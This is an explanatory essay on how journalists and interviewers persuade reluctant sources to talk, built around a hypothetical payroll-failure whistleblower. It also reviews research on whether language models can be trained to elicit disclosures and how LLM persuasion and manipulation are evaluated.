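# Persuading reluctant sources to share information, and whether language models can learn to do it

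## Why sources hold back, and what it means to persuade them

Journalists, police officers and intelligence officers depend on information from other people, some of whom don't want to share it. A *source* is a person who has information that an interviewer wants, and a *reluctant source* is one who could share it but withholds some or all of it. *Elicitation* is drawing information out of a person through conversation, and *disclosure* is what the source tells the interviewer. Practitioners have written handbooks on elicitation, and psychologists have run experiments on it. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn to do it.

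Suppose a company's new payroll system breaks down a week after launch and thousands of people go unpaid. One engineer knows it failed because her manager cancelled the last round of tests to meet a deadline, and she signed the launch form anyway. A reporter has left her a message, and she has not decided whether to call back.

### Unwilling or unable

The engineer has plenty of reasons to stay silent. Her manager may guess who talked and fire her. The story would embarrass colleagues she likes. She has never met the reporter and cannot tell whether he would keep her name out of print. She is ashamed of having signed the form, and she does not see what she would gain by talking. The journalist Steve Buttry, quoted by the US National Association of Science Writers (NASW, 2016), wrote of people with "strong and valid reasons not to talk to you". She also does not owe the reporter an answer.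 In another piece, excerpted by NASW (2015), Buttry pointed out that reporters have no subpoena power.

Research on silence at work gives a rough idea of how common such reasons are. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited through part-time MBA classes, about concerns they had kept from their bosses. Thirty-four had felt unable to raise an important issue at least once. Thirty percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "tattletale", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, 22.5% feared retaliation, and 20% wanted to spare somebody else. BI Norwegian Business School (2021) adds that some employees keep quiet to protect an advantage that their knowledge gives them. These findings apply only loosely to the press. The employees were deciding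 whether to speak to a superior, so distrust of an outsider was hardly a factor, and the fear of reprisal is probably worse for someone who talks to a reporter.

Persuasion only helps when a source is unwilling to share what she knows. Suppose the engineer is happy to talk, but she joined the team after the manager cancelled the tests and doesn't know what happened. Or she was there, but two years later she can't remember who was in the room. Or she remembers everything but explains it in jargon the reporter can't follow. In these cases she needs her old emails, time, or a plainer question rather than reassurance, and sometimes the reporter needs a different source.

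Treating sources as unwilling when they are unable to answer can also do harm. *Rapport building and witness memory* (2021) says that witness memories are fragile and that recalling an event takes concentration. It describes the police interviewer's task as getting witnesses to recall as much as possible without causing errors. A source who has nothing more to tell but feels that the interviewer expects more may start to guess.

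The interviewer's wording can also make a willing source leave things out. *How Interviewees Determine What Interviewers Want to Know* (2026) proposes that a very specific question narrows the source's attention to details that fit it, while a broad one brings a wider range of facts to mind. If the reporter asks whether the software crashed on launch day, the engineer may say yes without thinking of the cancelled tests.

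Unwillingness and inability to share information can look the same to an interviewer. Unwilling interviewees sometimes claim to have forgotten, as *How intelligence interviewees mentally identify relevant information* (2023) notes, so "I don't remember" doesn't reliably show which one is present. Research on artificial interviewers also mixes the two. In *NewsInterview*, Spangher, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a simulated news interview with eight types of source, including anxious and defensive sources as well as poor explainers and clueless sources.

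### Deciding fact by fact

Reluctant sources seldom withhold everything. The engineer might readily confirm the launch date, describe the tests after some hesitation and never name her manager. Neequaye, Luke and Kollback (2024) built a theory on this observation in *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews*. In their theory, a source decides separately whether to disclose each piece of information by comparing the possible gains and losses. These can affect the source or the source's friends or associates.

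To test the theory, the researchers asked 369 people to play an informant who knows about a criminal gang. Each participant read three scenarios, each with 16 pieces of information, and chose which pieces to pass to an investigator. Every piece came with two percentages, the chance that disclosing it would help the investigation and the chance that it would put the informant in danger. Participants earned points towards a cash prize for good choices and lost points for bad ones. The information was of four kinds, and participants made 17,712 decisions in total.

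| Kind of information | Stated chance of benefit | Stated chance of danger | Share disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | 50% | 15% | 49.5% |
| High-stakes | 50% | 50% | 38.2% |
| Low-stakes | 15% | 15% | 15.3% |
| Guarded | 15% | 50% | 12.1% |

Benefits clearly affected disclosure. For items with a low chance of danger, raising the chance of benefit from 15% to 50% multiplied the odds of disclosure by about 8.6 (a coefficient of 2.15 on the log-odds scale). The evidence on danger is much weaker. For low-benefit items, a higher chance of danger cut the estimated odds by about a third, but the margin of error included everything from a steep fall to a threefold rise. Danger probably does keep people quiet, even though this experiment didn't show it clearly. Neequaye and colleagues suspect that participants judged the danger from the story itself and paid little attention to the printed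 percentages. They also found that people differed widely in their sensitivity to risk, and they concede that missing a prize is much less serious than what real informants face.

On this account, the interviewer's job is to change the comparison. *How people decide what to disclose in investigative interviews*, from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, argues that if a source reveals a closely guarded fact, the interviewer has somehow changed what the source expects to lose or gain by telling. The reporter could lower the engineer's risk by agreeing to leave out details that identify her. He could also find out what she might want from the conversation. In *Why would anyone want to talk to a journalist?*, the journalist Don Ray lists dozens of motives, including outrage, guilt, and the wish to set the record straight or defend someone else.

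### Changing a belief and obtaining a disclosure

The reporter wants the engineer to do something she cannot take back. Most people think of persuasion as changing someone's mind, as when a columnist argues that management was to blame for the payroll failure. Readers who are convinced risk very little, since they can change their minds again the next day. The engineer already believes that management was to blame, and knows it better than the reporter does. He may have to change some of her other beliefs, such as whether he keeps his promises, but his success depends on the facts he obtains, so he could convince her completely of his honesty and still fail.

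Research on persuasive AI has mostly studied how to change people's views. Its central concept is often attitude change, which *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) defines as a change in the direction or strength of a person's evaluation of something. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a typical study, in which researchers measure participants' beliefs, let them talk with a language model and measure the beliefs again. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies and sorted their outcomes into attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

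Some newer studies do look at what people do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants on public policy, finance and health. After the conversation, they measured changes in belief and tested whether participants would make a commitment or put money behind their final view. This is closer to the engineer's position, because telling is also an act, but the participants had no secret to give up.

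Automated tests, in which a second language model usually stands in for the person, have the same gap. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). The tests measure changes in belief, the quality of arguments, or behaviour such as donating money, but none measures whether the model obtains information. The closest is a game in which the model must get its partner to say a codeword without noticing the trick, but the partner is not trying to withhold the word.

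A model with high persuasion scores may not be good at elicitation, since even the nine tests rank models differently. Among the eight that gave reliable scores, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

### The basic terms

Dementaviciute and colleagues treat *persuasion* as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication that appeals to their decision-making. The term covers both honest argument and manipulation. *Manipulation* is influence that works by trickery, hidden pressure or exploited weakness instead of by giving the person reasons. Philosophers have not agreed on an exact test for it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason.

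*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that people can deceive without lying, through true statements or even silence. Suppose the reporter truthfully tells the engineer that he has "spoken to several people on your team", but all of them hung up on him. He deceives her if she concludes that they gave him information.

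In *Coercion*, Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. He distinguishes threats, which propose to make a person worse off for refusing, from offers, which propose to make them better off for agreeing. When a reporter tells a source, "Talk to me and I'll leave your name out," it sounds like an offer, but it becomes a threat if the reporter had no intention of naming her until she refused.

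*Rapport* is a working relationship of respect and ease between interviewer and source. Researchers who study it do not all measure the same thing. *Addressing Current Issues in Assessing Professional Rapport* (Brouillard and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 111 articles and found 126 different measures. An *acknowledgement statement* is a remark that shows the interviewer has listened, such as "I see, that sounds scary" (Spangher and colleagues).

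A *language model* is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It writes a reply by making that prediction repeatedly. A *prompt* is the text the model receives before it writes. People steer the model by putting instructions in the prompt, such as to ask one short question at a time, or to answer as a nervous engineer who knows ten particular facts. With two such prompts, a researcher can stage an interview between an *interviewer model*, which asks the questions, and a *simulated source*, which answers them. Each separate fact the simulated source holds is an *information item*.

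*Reinforcement learning* gives each of a model's many attempts a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the game that Spangher and colleagues designed, the reward is the number of different information items the simulated source has disclosed by the end of the interview. Because the reward covers the whole conversation, training could in principle reinforce a kind remark in the second exchange that leads to a disclosure in the eighth.

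### What a good interview yields

A source can talk a great deal without revealing anything useful, so counting disclosures is a sensible start but not enough. Neequaye and colleagues point out that suspects with something to hide often volunteer details they think the interviewer already has, because this makes them look cooperative. An al-Qaeda training manual quoted by CREST told captured members to "say only the things that you agreed upon with your commander". The information therefore has to be new to the interviewer. It also has to be true, and some motives on Ray's list, such as a hidden agenda or a wish to divert attention, are reasons to doubt a source who seems eager. Finally, it has to be relevant. *Interpersonal sensemaking and cooperation in investigative interviews* (2025) describes the most important outcome of police interviews as information with some legal or operational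 value.

The other two criteria concern the source. A good interview leaves the person willing to talk again. This matters most where contact continues for months, as it does between police handlers and their informants. *The impact of rapport on intelligence yield* (2020) studied telephone calls between the two. It also matters with the engineer, who may remember a second detail next week or know a colleague who was in the room.

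The interviewer should also not harm the source, which means not mistreating them or hiding a danger they would want to know about. Talking may still have bad consequences, since a suspect who gives a true account may go to prison for it. Murray's *How to build trust and get reluctant sources to talk*, a summary of a conference of investigative reporters, reports that the television journalist Tony Kovaleski stressed that reluctant sources must understand the risks. Following this advice can lose a source, since an engineer who hears exactly how her manager might identify her may well decide not to call back.

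## Getting a reluctant source to agree to talk

The reporter can't warn the engineer about anything until she returns his call. Much of the published advice on getting a source to call back comes from two places. One is a handout by Eric Nalder, an American investigative reporter with two Pulitzer Prizes. It circulates in several versions, including *The Art of the Interview*. The other is the annual conference of Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), a US association. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) has written up several of its panels.

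This advice rests on experience and remembered successes, and none of these advisers offers a controlled test of it. Reporters remember the people who finally talked, but probably forget many who threw the letter away. In *Interviews* (2018), a longer version of the handout, Nalder bases his advice on 35 years of reporting and 20 years of teaching, and says he borrowed many of the techniques from psychiatrists, police officers, FBI agents and lawyers.

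Even when an approach works, it can be hard to tell why. In GIJN's *How to Land — and ‘Nail’ — the Accountability Interview*, the television reporter Rebecca Aguilar recalls turning up without an appointment at the office of a man who ran a government dental service. He called her back the next day, and Aguilar thinks he did so because she had been "all happy and cheery". But she had also told his assistant that she wanted to discuss "some concerns", which would make most officials call back.

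### Motives and fears

Ray advises journalists to work out a person's likely motives before speaking to them. Besides general reasons for talking, he lists reasons for choosing one journalist over another. A source may have read the journalist's work and liked it, or may think the journalist is easy to fool. Some people reward the reporter who persists, while others reward the one who hasn't pestered them. The reporter can use the list to think up possible motives, but not to determine which one applies to the engineer.

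A reporter can find out more by asking what the source is afraid of. Nalder advises reporters never to argue with reluctant sources but to "interview their fears", because people sometimes realize as they talk that they had imagined the danger. The Open Notebook's *Difficult Interviews Cheat Sheet* (2018) suggests asking, "What specifically are you worried about?"

The answer matters because general reassurance may not address the source's particular worry. Speaking to the panel that Aguilar sat on, Robert Lopez of the *Los Angeles Times* described a source who let him look at a document in a college sexual harassment case but not copy it. The source didn't want to be identified, and Lopez's promise to withhold the name would not have been enough if only a few people had seen the document. He and the source worked out how many people might have it and agreed on a truthful description that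 didn't point to the source. Lopez then phoned everyone who had seen it. He did this so that a larger group of insiders could say a reporter had contacted them, rather than to get more information.

NewsLab, a journalism training site, suggests responses to common refusals. If people have no time, the reporter can offer to ride to work with them. If they see no reason to talk, the reporter can explain what only they can add. If they don't know what to say, the reporter may have picked the wrong person.

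### The first contact

*Contacting Sources and Arranging Interviews*, a guide for beginners, recommends that a first request give the reporter's name, outlet and topic, explain why the interview is worth the person's time, and estimate how long it will take. It suggests an email subject line such as "Media Request". That works for a professor or a press office, but it could get the engineer fired if it appeared in her work inbox. The Online News Association's *Confidential sources*, written mainly by Steve Buttry, reminds reporters that an employer may check the records of a company phone or email account. Nalder would contact whistleblowers and other reluctant people at home.

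At IRE's 2013 conference, Raquel Rutledge and Michael Isikoff recommended sending a real letter that explains what the reporter is doing and why (Griffin, 2013, *Getting skeptical sources to talk*). A letter gives a nervous source time to think. A phone call lets the reporter answer an objection, but the source can also refuse right away.

Aguilar also uses go-betweens, giving an official's friends, pastor or yoga teacher a copy of her past work to pass on. Dean Nelson, a journalist and teacher whose advice NewsLab summarised in 2020, spent weeks trying to reach the president of a utility. Eventually the president's assistant gave Nelson the president's mobile number and told him when the man would be stuck in traffic on the New Jersey Turnpike. These methods suit prominent people, but they suit the engineer less well because each go-between is one more person who knows that a reporter is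 looking for her.

The advisers seem to differ on turning up unannounced mostly because they have different people in mind. Aguilar says that a polite visit to an official's office rarely produces an interview on the spot but can lead to one later. In GIJN's *Tips for Getting New or Reluctant Sources to Talk*, the television reporter Chris Papst describes planning such an encounter with an official who had avoided him. He prepared his opening question, studied the exits and decided how far his crew would follow. By contrast, Jenna Bourne, another television reporter, said of victims of abuse and trauma, "They do not owe their stories to us." Buttry made a similar distinction. By NASW's account, his advice on reluctant sources was not about politicians who shut out the press in a fit of pique. The engineer holds no public office, so the case for surprising her at her door is weak, even though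 her home is the safest place to send a letter.

### What to say and what to offer

Nelson suggests telling people that the story needs their "unique perspective", or simply asking for their help. Nalder suggests a similar line under "Lost reporter": "Who is going to explain this to me if you don't?" The question is honest if the reporter really doesn't understand. But Nalder also advises reporters to seem as if they already know, for example by asking an official why he fired the whistleblower, not whether he did. Rutledge and Isikoff similarly say that the more sources think the reporter knows, the better.

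They also suggest mentioning something the source may feel the need to correct. Nalder once did this by accident when he repeated an inaccurate detail to a police officer, who pulled out a report to correct him. Deliberately using a claim he knew was false would break his own rule, "Never lie." Cary Aspinwall of the Marshall Project, a US news organisation that covers criminal justice, gets the same effect without lying. When people ask for emailed questions, she sends a memo describing what will be in the story. Some agree to an interview because they think she has "got stuff wrong".

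Her memo comes close to breaking a rule in *Contacting Sources and Arranging Interviews*, which tells reporters never to send questions or a draft in advance because sources may rehearse their answers or try to edit the story. Lopez also dislikes written questions, because he can't write the next one until he has heard the last answer. The Open Notebook accepts them if the only alternative is leaving someone out of the story. A summary of the findings gives people something to correct without giving them the text, which is probably why investigative reporters are comfortable with it. Many send a formal version, the "no surprises" letter, near the end of an investigation, and the engineer's manager should get one. GIJN explains that the letter lists what the reporters plan to publish and gives a deadline for replying.

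Reporters can offer other things too. Aguilar's most effective pitch is that she has documents to show. Lopez gives victims of sexual abuse his earlier stories to show that he named no survivors. Bourne tells people who else has gone on the record and how their own account might help fix a problem, but warns against promising too much. Nalder likes to tell nervous people that talking to him is "no big deal", but only when he can say so honestly. The reporter can't say that to the engineer, because talking is a very big deal for her.

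Opinions on small talk also differ. Nalder will chat about a poodle to keep a door from closing, and Rutledge and Isikoff don't mind if the conversation is completely irrelevant, so long as it continues. In a tip sheet for The Open Notebook, Katherine J. Wu recommends returning to lighter subjects when an interview gets stuck. Nelson would start with easy questions but not spend long on trivia. GIJN notes that people in some East Asian societies may take offence at a reporter who skips the formalities. But if a reporter calls the engineer to talk about her dog, she may suspect he is hiding something.

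### How long to keep trying

Nalder tries again a day later, a week later and, if the story is important enough, a year later. He has spent more than three years getting information from some people. *Contacting Sources and Arranging Interviews* recommends changing the channel and the argument each time instead of sending the same message every day. Aguilar aims to be "stubbornly nice" and gives officials in trouble "time to breathe", while letting them know what she is finding.

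A reporter interviewed in the Ryerson Review of Journalism's *How To* went further, saying that "Everybody talks" if you can unlock their fear. The reporter couldn't think of many people who had refused, but refusals are easy to forget. Andrés Cediel, a documentary producer who has reported on rape, took the opposite view at the session that Murray summarised. He did not press his sources because "It had to be their decision".

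If the engineer doesn't answer a voicemail, she may not have heard it or may still be thinking, so a second attempt is reasonable. But if she says no and gives a reason, repeated attempts add pressure without telling her anything new.

### The terms of the conversation

Once the engineer is willing to consider talking, she needs to know what the reporter may do with what she tells him. Journalists have shorthand terms for this, and the US news agency Associated Press (AP, 2024) uses four.

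| Term | What the reporter may publish | How the story identifies the source |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | The information, with no caveats | By name |
| Background | The information, on conditions agreed with the source | Usually by a description of the source's position |
| Deep background | The information | Not at all |
| Off the record | Nothing | Not at all |

Each arrangement protects the source less than it seems to. On background, a description such as "an engineer on the payroll team" may fit only three people. Deep background removes the description, but the facts can still identify her if few people knew them. Even an off-the-record remark can lead to a published story. AP, for example, generally allows its reporters to seek the same information on the record from other sources.

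People also define these terms differently. Nelson uses "background" for material that helps a reporter understand a subject but isn't quoted. Under Oxford University Press' *Levels of Attribution*, a reporter may quote a source on background directly without giving the name. An engineer who agreed to "background" in Nelson's sense could find her own words quoted in the newspaper. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* therefore tells reporters to drop the jargon and say plainly what they will and won't publish.

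The term "anonymous" also causes confusion. According to Buttry's guide, a truly anonymous source is someone whose identity even the journalist doesn't know. Most unnamed people in news stories are confidential sources, whose identities the journalist knows and has promised not to reveal.

A reporter and a source must settle the terms before they talk, because the default is on the record. In October 2025 the federal prosecutor Lindsey Halligan began texting the legal journalist Anna Bower about a case she was prosecuting. Bower (2025) recounts in *Anna, Lindsey Halligan Here* that neither of them mentioned terms. Nine days later, five minutes before Bower's deadline for comment, Halligan wrote that everything she had sent was off the record. She argued that this was obvious because they had used an encrypted app with disappearing messages. Bower replied that she couldn't decide that in retrospect,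 and published the exchange. The Canadian Journalism Foundation likewise says that a source can't take an interview off the record at the end without the reporter's permission. Though fair to a prosecutor who deals with the press, this rule is harsh on someone who has never met a reporter. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative says that reporters may need to tell inexperienced people that their words may appear in print.

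Advice differs on whether a reporter should offer a reluctant source anonymity before she asks for it. Buttry's guide says that confidentiality can start the conversation, and that vulnerable people have a better claim to it than powerful ones. Once sources trust the reporter, they may agree to put some of what they said on the record. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative says a reporter should never start by offering anonymity, partly because unnamed sources weaken readers' trust. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey that it cites, 68% of Americans said an anonymous source affected whether they found a story credible. A reporter can avoid choosing between the two approaches by saying in his first message that he and the source can agree on terms before she tells him anything.

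Advisers also differ on whether to go off the record at all. Nalder calls off-the-record information useless and avoids it. ProPublica's *It’s Not Me, It’s You* recommends off-the-record meetings to build trust when no story is under way, even at the risk of hearing something important that the reporter can't print.

When sources insist on speaking on background, Nalder uses a technique he calls ratcheting. He makes a formal agreement with them and tells them he will try to change it later. After the interview, he picks out a harmless quote and asks why they can't say it on the record. If they agree, he moves on to a slightly riskier one, and he has put a whole notebook on the record this way. The warning at the start makes this more defensible, but a source who agrees to one quote at a time may end up putting more on the record than she would have agreed to all at once.

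### What a promise cannot cover

A reporter's promise of confidentiality doesn't bind anyone else. Most newsrooms require reporters to tell an editor who the source is, so the reporter shouldn't promise to tell no one. RTDNA's *Using Confidential Sources*, guidance for broadcasters, says to explain this to the source. A court can also order a reporter to name a source. Stern's *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* (2026) describes a case in which a scientist subpoenaed a journalist for her sources, and argues that the US Supreme Court should hear it.

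Investigators may also look for the source's name themselves. In a leak case, US authorities seized devices from the home of a *Washington Post* reporter. A judge barred them from searching everything unsupervised and said he would review the contents himself (Kunzelman, 2026, *Judge bars government from 'wholesale' search of Washington Post reporter's seized devices*). In November a federal appeals court blocked the Justice Department from searching journalists' records in a national security leak investigation (Tameez, 2026, *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists' records*). These rulings help journalists, but a source can't know in advance how a court will rule. The engineer has more to fear from her employer, who can search her company laptop without a court order.

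### From first message to agreed terms

Suppose the reporter has a copy of the launch form, with the engineer's signature and a blank where the date of the last tests should be. He leaves a voicemail on her personal phone, giving his name and newspaper. He says he is writing about the payroll failure and that they can agree on terms before she tells him anything.

She doesn't reply. Six days later he posts a one-page letter to her home. He writes that he has the form but can't tell from it what happened with the last tests, and that she is one of the few people who could explain. He encloses two earlier stories in which he protected his sources and gives a number to call from a private phone. He says he won't write again if she would rather not talk.

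The source calls the reporter that weekend to say she can't help. He asks what worries her most. She says only four people knew about the cancelled tests, so her manager could work out who had talked even if the story didn't name her. The reporter agrees that he can't rule that out. He says he can keep her name out of the paper, but his editor will know it, and a court could order him to reveal it. He tells her what he would do in that case. He offers to look for a document or a second person to confirm the cancellation, so that the story doesn't depend on her.

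They agree that he may use what she tells him about the tests only if he can confirm it elsewhere. He will attribute it to "a person with knowledge of the launch" and won't quote her. If she knowingly lies to him, the agreement ends. Then she asks about the form. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative advises reporters to define such deals narrowly and keep the right to name the source elsewhere in the story, because leaving one name out of a list can draw attention to it. She doesn't want her name anywhere, so he agrees not to name any of the people who signed. He tells her that he may later ask her to say some of it on the record, and that she can refuse. She gives him half an hour on Sunday.

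## Matching the approach to the kind of source

The reporter has half an hour with the engineer and has to decide how to talk to her. Experienced interviewers often advise matching the approach to the person. Spangher and colleagues turned this advice into a scheme for their simulated news interview, pairing each of its eight types of source, or *source personas*, with a way of speaking that should make that person more forthcoming. Their scheme assumes that *tailoring*, or choosing what to say based on the listener's personality or present state, works.

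### The eight personas

| Persona | How it shows in speech | Recommended approach | Sample phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | Doubts whether to give the interview at all | Reassure, be patient, avoid anything threatening | "I will be as fair as possible." |
| Avoidant | Answers briefly, stays vague, changes the subject | Make light small talk, ask short questions, leave space | "And that happened when?" |
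| Adversarial | Attacks the interviewer or the question | Cite research, persist, repeat the question | "Earlier you stated..." |
| Defensive | Hears criticism and justifies past decisions at length | Use neutral language, show understanding | "I see why you made that choice." |
| Straightforward | Answers clearly and in detail | Be direct and brief | "What were the key points, in your view?" |
| Poor explainer | Rambles or loses the thread | Ask simple, structured questions and encourage | "Explain that part again in smaller steps." |
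| Dominating | Takes over, talks at length, strays off topic | Acknowledge expertise, offer some control | "You have experience, what do you suggest?" |
| Clueless | Seems confused by the topic and the questions | Break the topic into parts and guide firmly | "Start with something simple." |

Spangher and colleagues use "persuasion" to also cover making people comfortable and acknowledging them, which is why the table has a row for straightforward sources even though they need no persuading.

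The researchers also wrote longer instructions for the interviewer model, asking it to be more assertive with adversarial sources, and to let dominating sources lead but bring them back when they wander. One version suggests reassuring anxious sources that they "won't get in trouble". A reporter couldn't honestly say that to the engineer, who could lose her job.

### What the textbooks contribute

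Spangher and colleagues credit two journalism textbooks, Gail Sedorkin's *Interviewing* and Tony Harcup's *Journalism: Principles and Practice*. They say Sedorkin explains how to speak to sources who are reluctant, defensive or bad at explaining things, and that the line about being as fair as possible reflects her advice on anxious sources. But they also say they created the personas and compiled the techniques themselves, "informed by" examples in the two books, so the eight-way division in the table is theirs rather than Sedorkin's or Harcup's.

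Sedorkin, who worked as a radio and newspaper journalist in Australia before teaching journalism, arranges her book differently. *Interviewing* (Sedorkin, 2011) follows the order of the work, from research through breaking the ice to the questions, and then covers print, broadcast, telephone and email interviews. The third edition (Sedorkin and Forbes, 2023) keeps roughly that order, and no chapter title in either edition names a kind of person. The first edition (Sedorkin and McGregor, 2002) distinguished "soft" from "hard" interviews, but this classifies interviews rather than people. Spangher and colleagues cite a fourth edition from 2015, eight years before the third came out, so readers who want to check what the paper borrowed will have trouble finding the right pages.

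Much of Sedorkin's advice applies to every kind of source. Asked for the most important technique in *Interview with Gail Sedorkin* (Ball, 2002), she named preparation and listening, and added that "you won't get anywhere without preparation". *Icebreakers*, by Sedorkin, Forbes and colleagues, recommends opening with something that shows the reporter has researched the person, as a way to relax both the source and the interviewer.

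*The who, what, where, when, why and how of journalism* (Harcup, 2015) is a general introduction to journalism based partly on interviews with working journalists. Harcup observes that opinion polls regularly place journalists near the bottom for trustworthiness, alongside politicians and estate agents. He quotes the journalist Jemima Kiss, who often feels the need to tell people, "I'm not that kind of journalist." This matters for the anxious persona because, if most people are wary of reporters to begin with, a source's wariness in the first few minutes is very weak evidence about her personality.

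Other practitioners sort sources differently. McKenzie, in *You're not going to print that, are you?*, reports that Joann Rodgers of Johns Hopkins University divides researchers into seven categories, including "Scarlet O'Haras", who keep postponing the interview and need a firm date, and "Übermenschen", who think nobody else could understand their work and should be asked to explain it. The Write Life's *Reporters, Know These 3 Source Types?* (2017) lists the "Yep-Noper", the "Big Talker" and the "Micromanager". Each list reflects the people its adviser usually deals with, who are scientists for Rodgers and often local business owners for The Write Life. Paul Connolly, a broadcast trainer whose advice appears in *Ten steps to become an interviewing maestro*, instead teaches reporters to recognise and adapt to emotional states, such as that of a football manager whose team has just let in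 a last-minute goal.

Because there is so little agreement on how many types of source there are, or whether they are types at all, the eight personas work best as a checklist. If an interview is going badly, the reporter can go through the list to look for what might be wrong.

### Why each approach might work

The reasons below are plausible, but Spangher and colleagues used a simulation, so they did not test whether real anxious or defensive people open up when they hear these phrases.

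Reassurance can reduce what an anxious source expects to lose by talking, if it addresses the right worry. "I will be as fair as possible" may calm someone who fears a hostile article, but it does little for the engineer. Another of the suggested phrases, "If you're not comfortable now, I can come back later," would suit her better because it gives her a way to stop. Evidence probably reassures people more than promises do. The investigative reporters on GIJN's panel recommended lowering officials' anxiety by showing knowledge of the subject and a record of fairness. IJNet's *Loosening Lips* (2018) suggests taking a nervous source for a walk, which at least means the person doesn't have to sit across a table from a reporter taking notes.

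Avoidant sources answer in generalities. In one of Spangher and colleagues' sample replies, an avoidant source asked about delays says that "everything's under control now". A short question such as "And that happened when?" is harder to dodge because the natural answer is a date. Silence can also help. The Open Notebook points out that a source who pauses may still be deciding what else to share, and a reporter who jumps in with the next question will never hear it. Press Gazette's *Using silence is a powerful interview tactic* (2007) describes an interview as a conversation for the source and an interrogation for the reporter. That may be part of why silence works, since people tend to fill awkward gaps in ordinary conversation. A long stare can feel like pressure, though. IJNet's *How Deep Listening can transform your journalism* recommends a warm silence and says that encouraging expressions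 and small signs of attention lead people to share more.

A reporter needs facts when dealing with an adversarial source, because the source risks nothing by denying everything if the reporter appears to have none. The adversarial source in the researchers' prompts first insults the interviewer and then says, "There have been no delays in the project." If the reporter can produce a schedule showing two missed deadlines, a source who repeats that claim may see it in print next to the schedule. The schedule also counters the insult by showing that the reporter has done his work. But the source may then admit only what the schedule proves. The best document therefore leaves a question for the source to answer, like the launch form with its missing test date.

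A defensive source hears "why" as an accusation and spends the interview rebutting it. Validation, or showing that a person's feelings or reasons make sense, may let the source admit to a decision without also admitting to being a fool. The order of questions can have some of the same effect. Sher (2023), in *Investigative Interviews*, uses Gayle King's CBS interview with the singer R. Kelly, then facing accusations of sexual abuse, to teach a sequence of information, emotion and accountability. King began by asking why Kelly had agreed to the interview. She then asked which lies disturbed him most, which let him give his side before she asked whether he had done anything wrong and why so many women would tell these stories about him.

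Dominating sources want status, and deferring to them as experts gives them some, which adds to what they gain by talking. GIJN's panel used a similar approach with officials, showing them new evidence and asking for their opinions. Some sources also want control. When a cancer survivor asked to see a story before publication, The Write Life's contributor instead gave her a list of her quotes and the facts. She changed several items, which resolved the issue.

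### Sources who need help

The table also gives persuasive phrases for poor explainers and clueless sources, but neither is necessarily holding anything back. A poor explainer has the information but can't put it in order. The reporter can help by asking what went wrong first, then what happened next. He can also ask the source to show or draw what he means. The Write Life notes that some people can show you something wonderful but have trouble talking about it, and an engineer who struggles to describe a test schedule might draw it in a minute.

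A clueless source may have nothing to give, so simple questions are useful mainly because they reveal what the person does know. Spangher and colleagues also recommend guiding such sources with examples and prompts, but this is risky in a real interview. If the reporter suggests that suppliers might have caused the delay, a confused source may agree just to be helpful. In the researchers' sample, the clueless source who has warmed to the interviewer replies, "maybe it was the, uh, supply issues?" A reporter who recorded this guess as a disclosure could print something false. It is better to ask "How do you know?" and "Who would know more about this?"

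The confusion may also be the interviewer's fault. Sher's rule is "Don't blame the interviewee", because stupid questions lead to stupid answers. A payroll clerk who seems confused by a reporter's question about regression testing may still remember exactly which morning the payslips came out wrong.

Spangher and colleagues' prompt for the anxious persona describes someone who is unsure whether to give the interview and whether they know the information. Either doubt can lead a source to say, "I'm not sure I'm the right person to ask." Reassurance helps when the source is unsure about giving the interview, but when they're unsure they know the information, the reporter needs another source.

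### One question, three sources

Suppose the payroll project also cost more than planned, and the reporter asks three people, "Why did the project go over budget?"

On Sunday, the engineer is anxious. She says, "I don't know if I should get into that. Who else has seen those numbers?" A good reply is, "You don't have to answer that. Are you worried about the figure itself, or that someone could tell it came from you?" If she fears that someone could trace the figure to her, he can look for it elsewhere and ask her about something that more people know. Replying, "You signed the launch form, so you must have known," would be a mistake, because it would remind her of what she is ashamed of and make her sound like the target of the story.

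Her manager is defensive. Spangher and colleagues wrote a defensive persona's reply to the same question, and it would fit the manager: "It's not really fair to say the project went over budget." The source then mentions unexpected challenges and says anyone would have made similar decisions. An interviewer could use the manager's own words to ask for facts: "What came up that you hadn't planned for?" Asking "So none of this was your fault?" would invite more self-defence.

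The reporter still needs to check the answer. When the defensive source in the researchers' sample finally opens up, the source says that material prices rose, "which were out of our control". That may be true, but it is also the explanation that best excuses the speaker. The reporter should then ask which costs the manager could control and whether there are invoices.

The third person is a consultant who likes to run the conversation. The dominating source in the prompts answers the budget question with "let me first start by explaining the history of this project" and soon moves on to the incredible team. If the reporter says, "That's impressive, how did you find them all?", the consultant will talk at length about recruitment. "Please just answer the question" takes away the status the consultant wants. The reporter could instead try, "You know this team better than anyone. Which part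 of it cost more than you expected?" The Write Life recommends interrupting this way, with a question that connects what the source is saying to what the story needs. In its example, a professor goes on about a conference when the story is about students, so the writer says it sounds great and asks whether any students went along.

### Misreading the source

The engineer's question about who has seen the numbers could easily sound hostile, because she has answered a question with a suspicious question of her own. If the reporter takes her for an adversarial source, he'll follow the table and respond by citing his documents and repeating himself. She'll probably conclude that he is building a case against her and leave.

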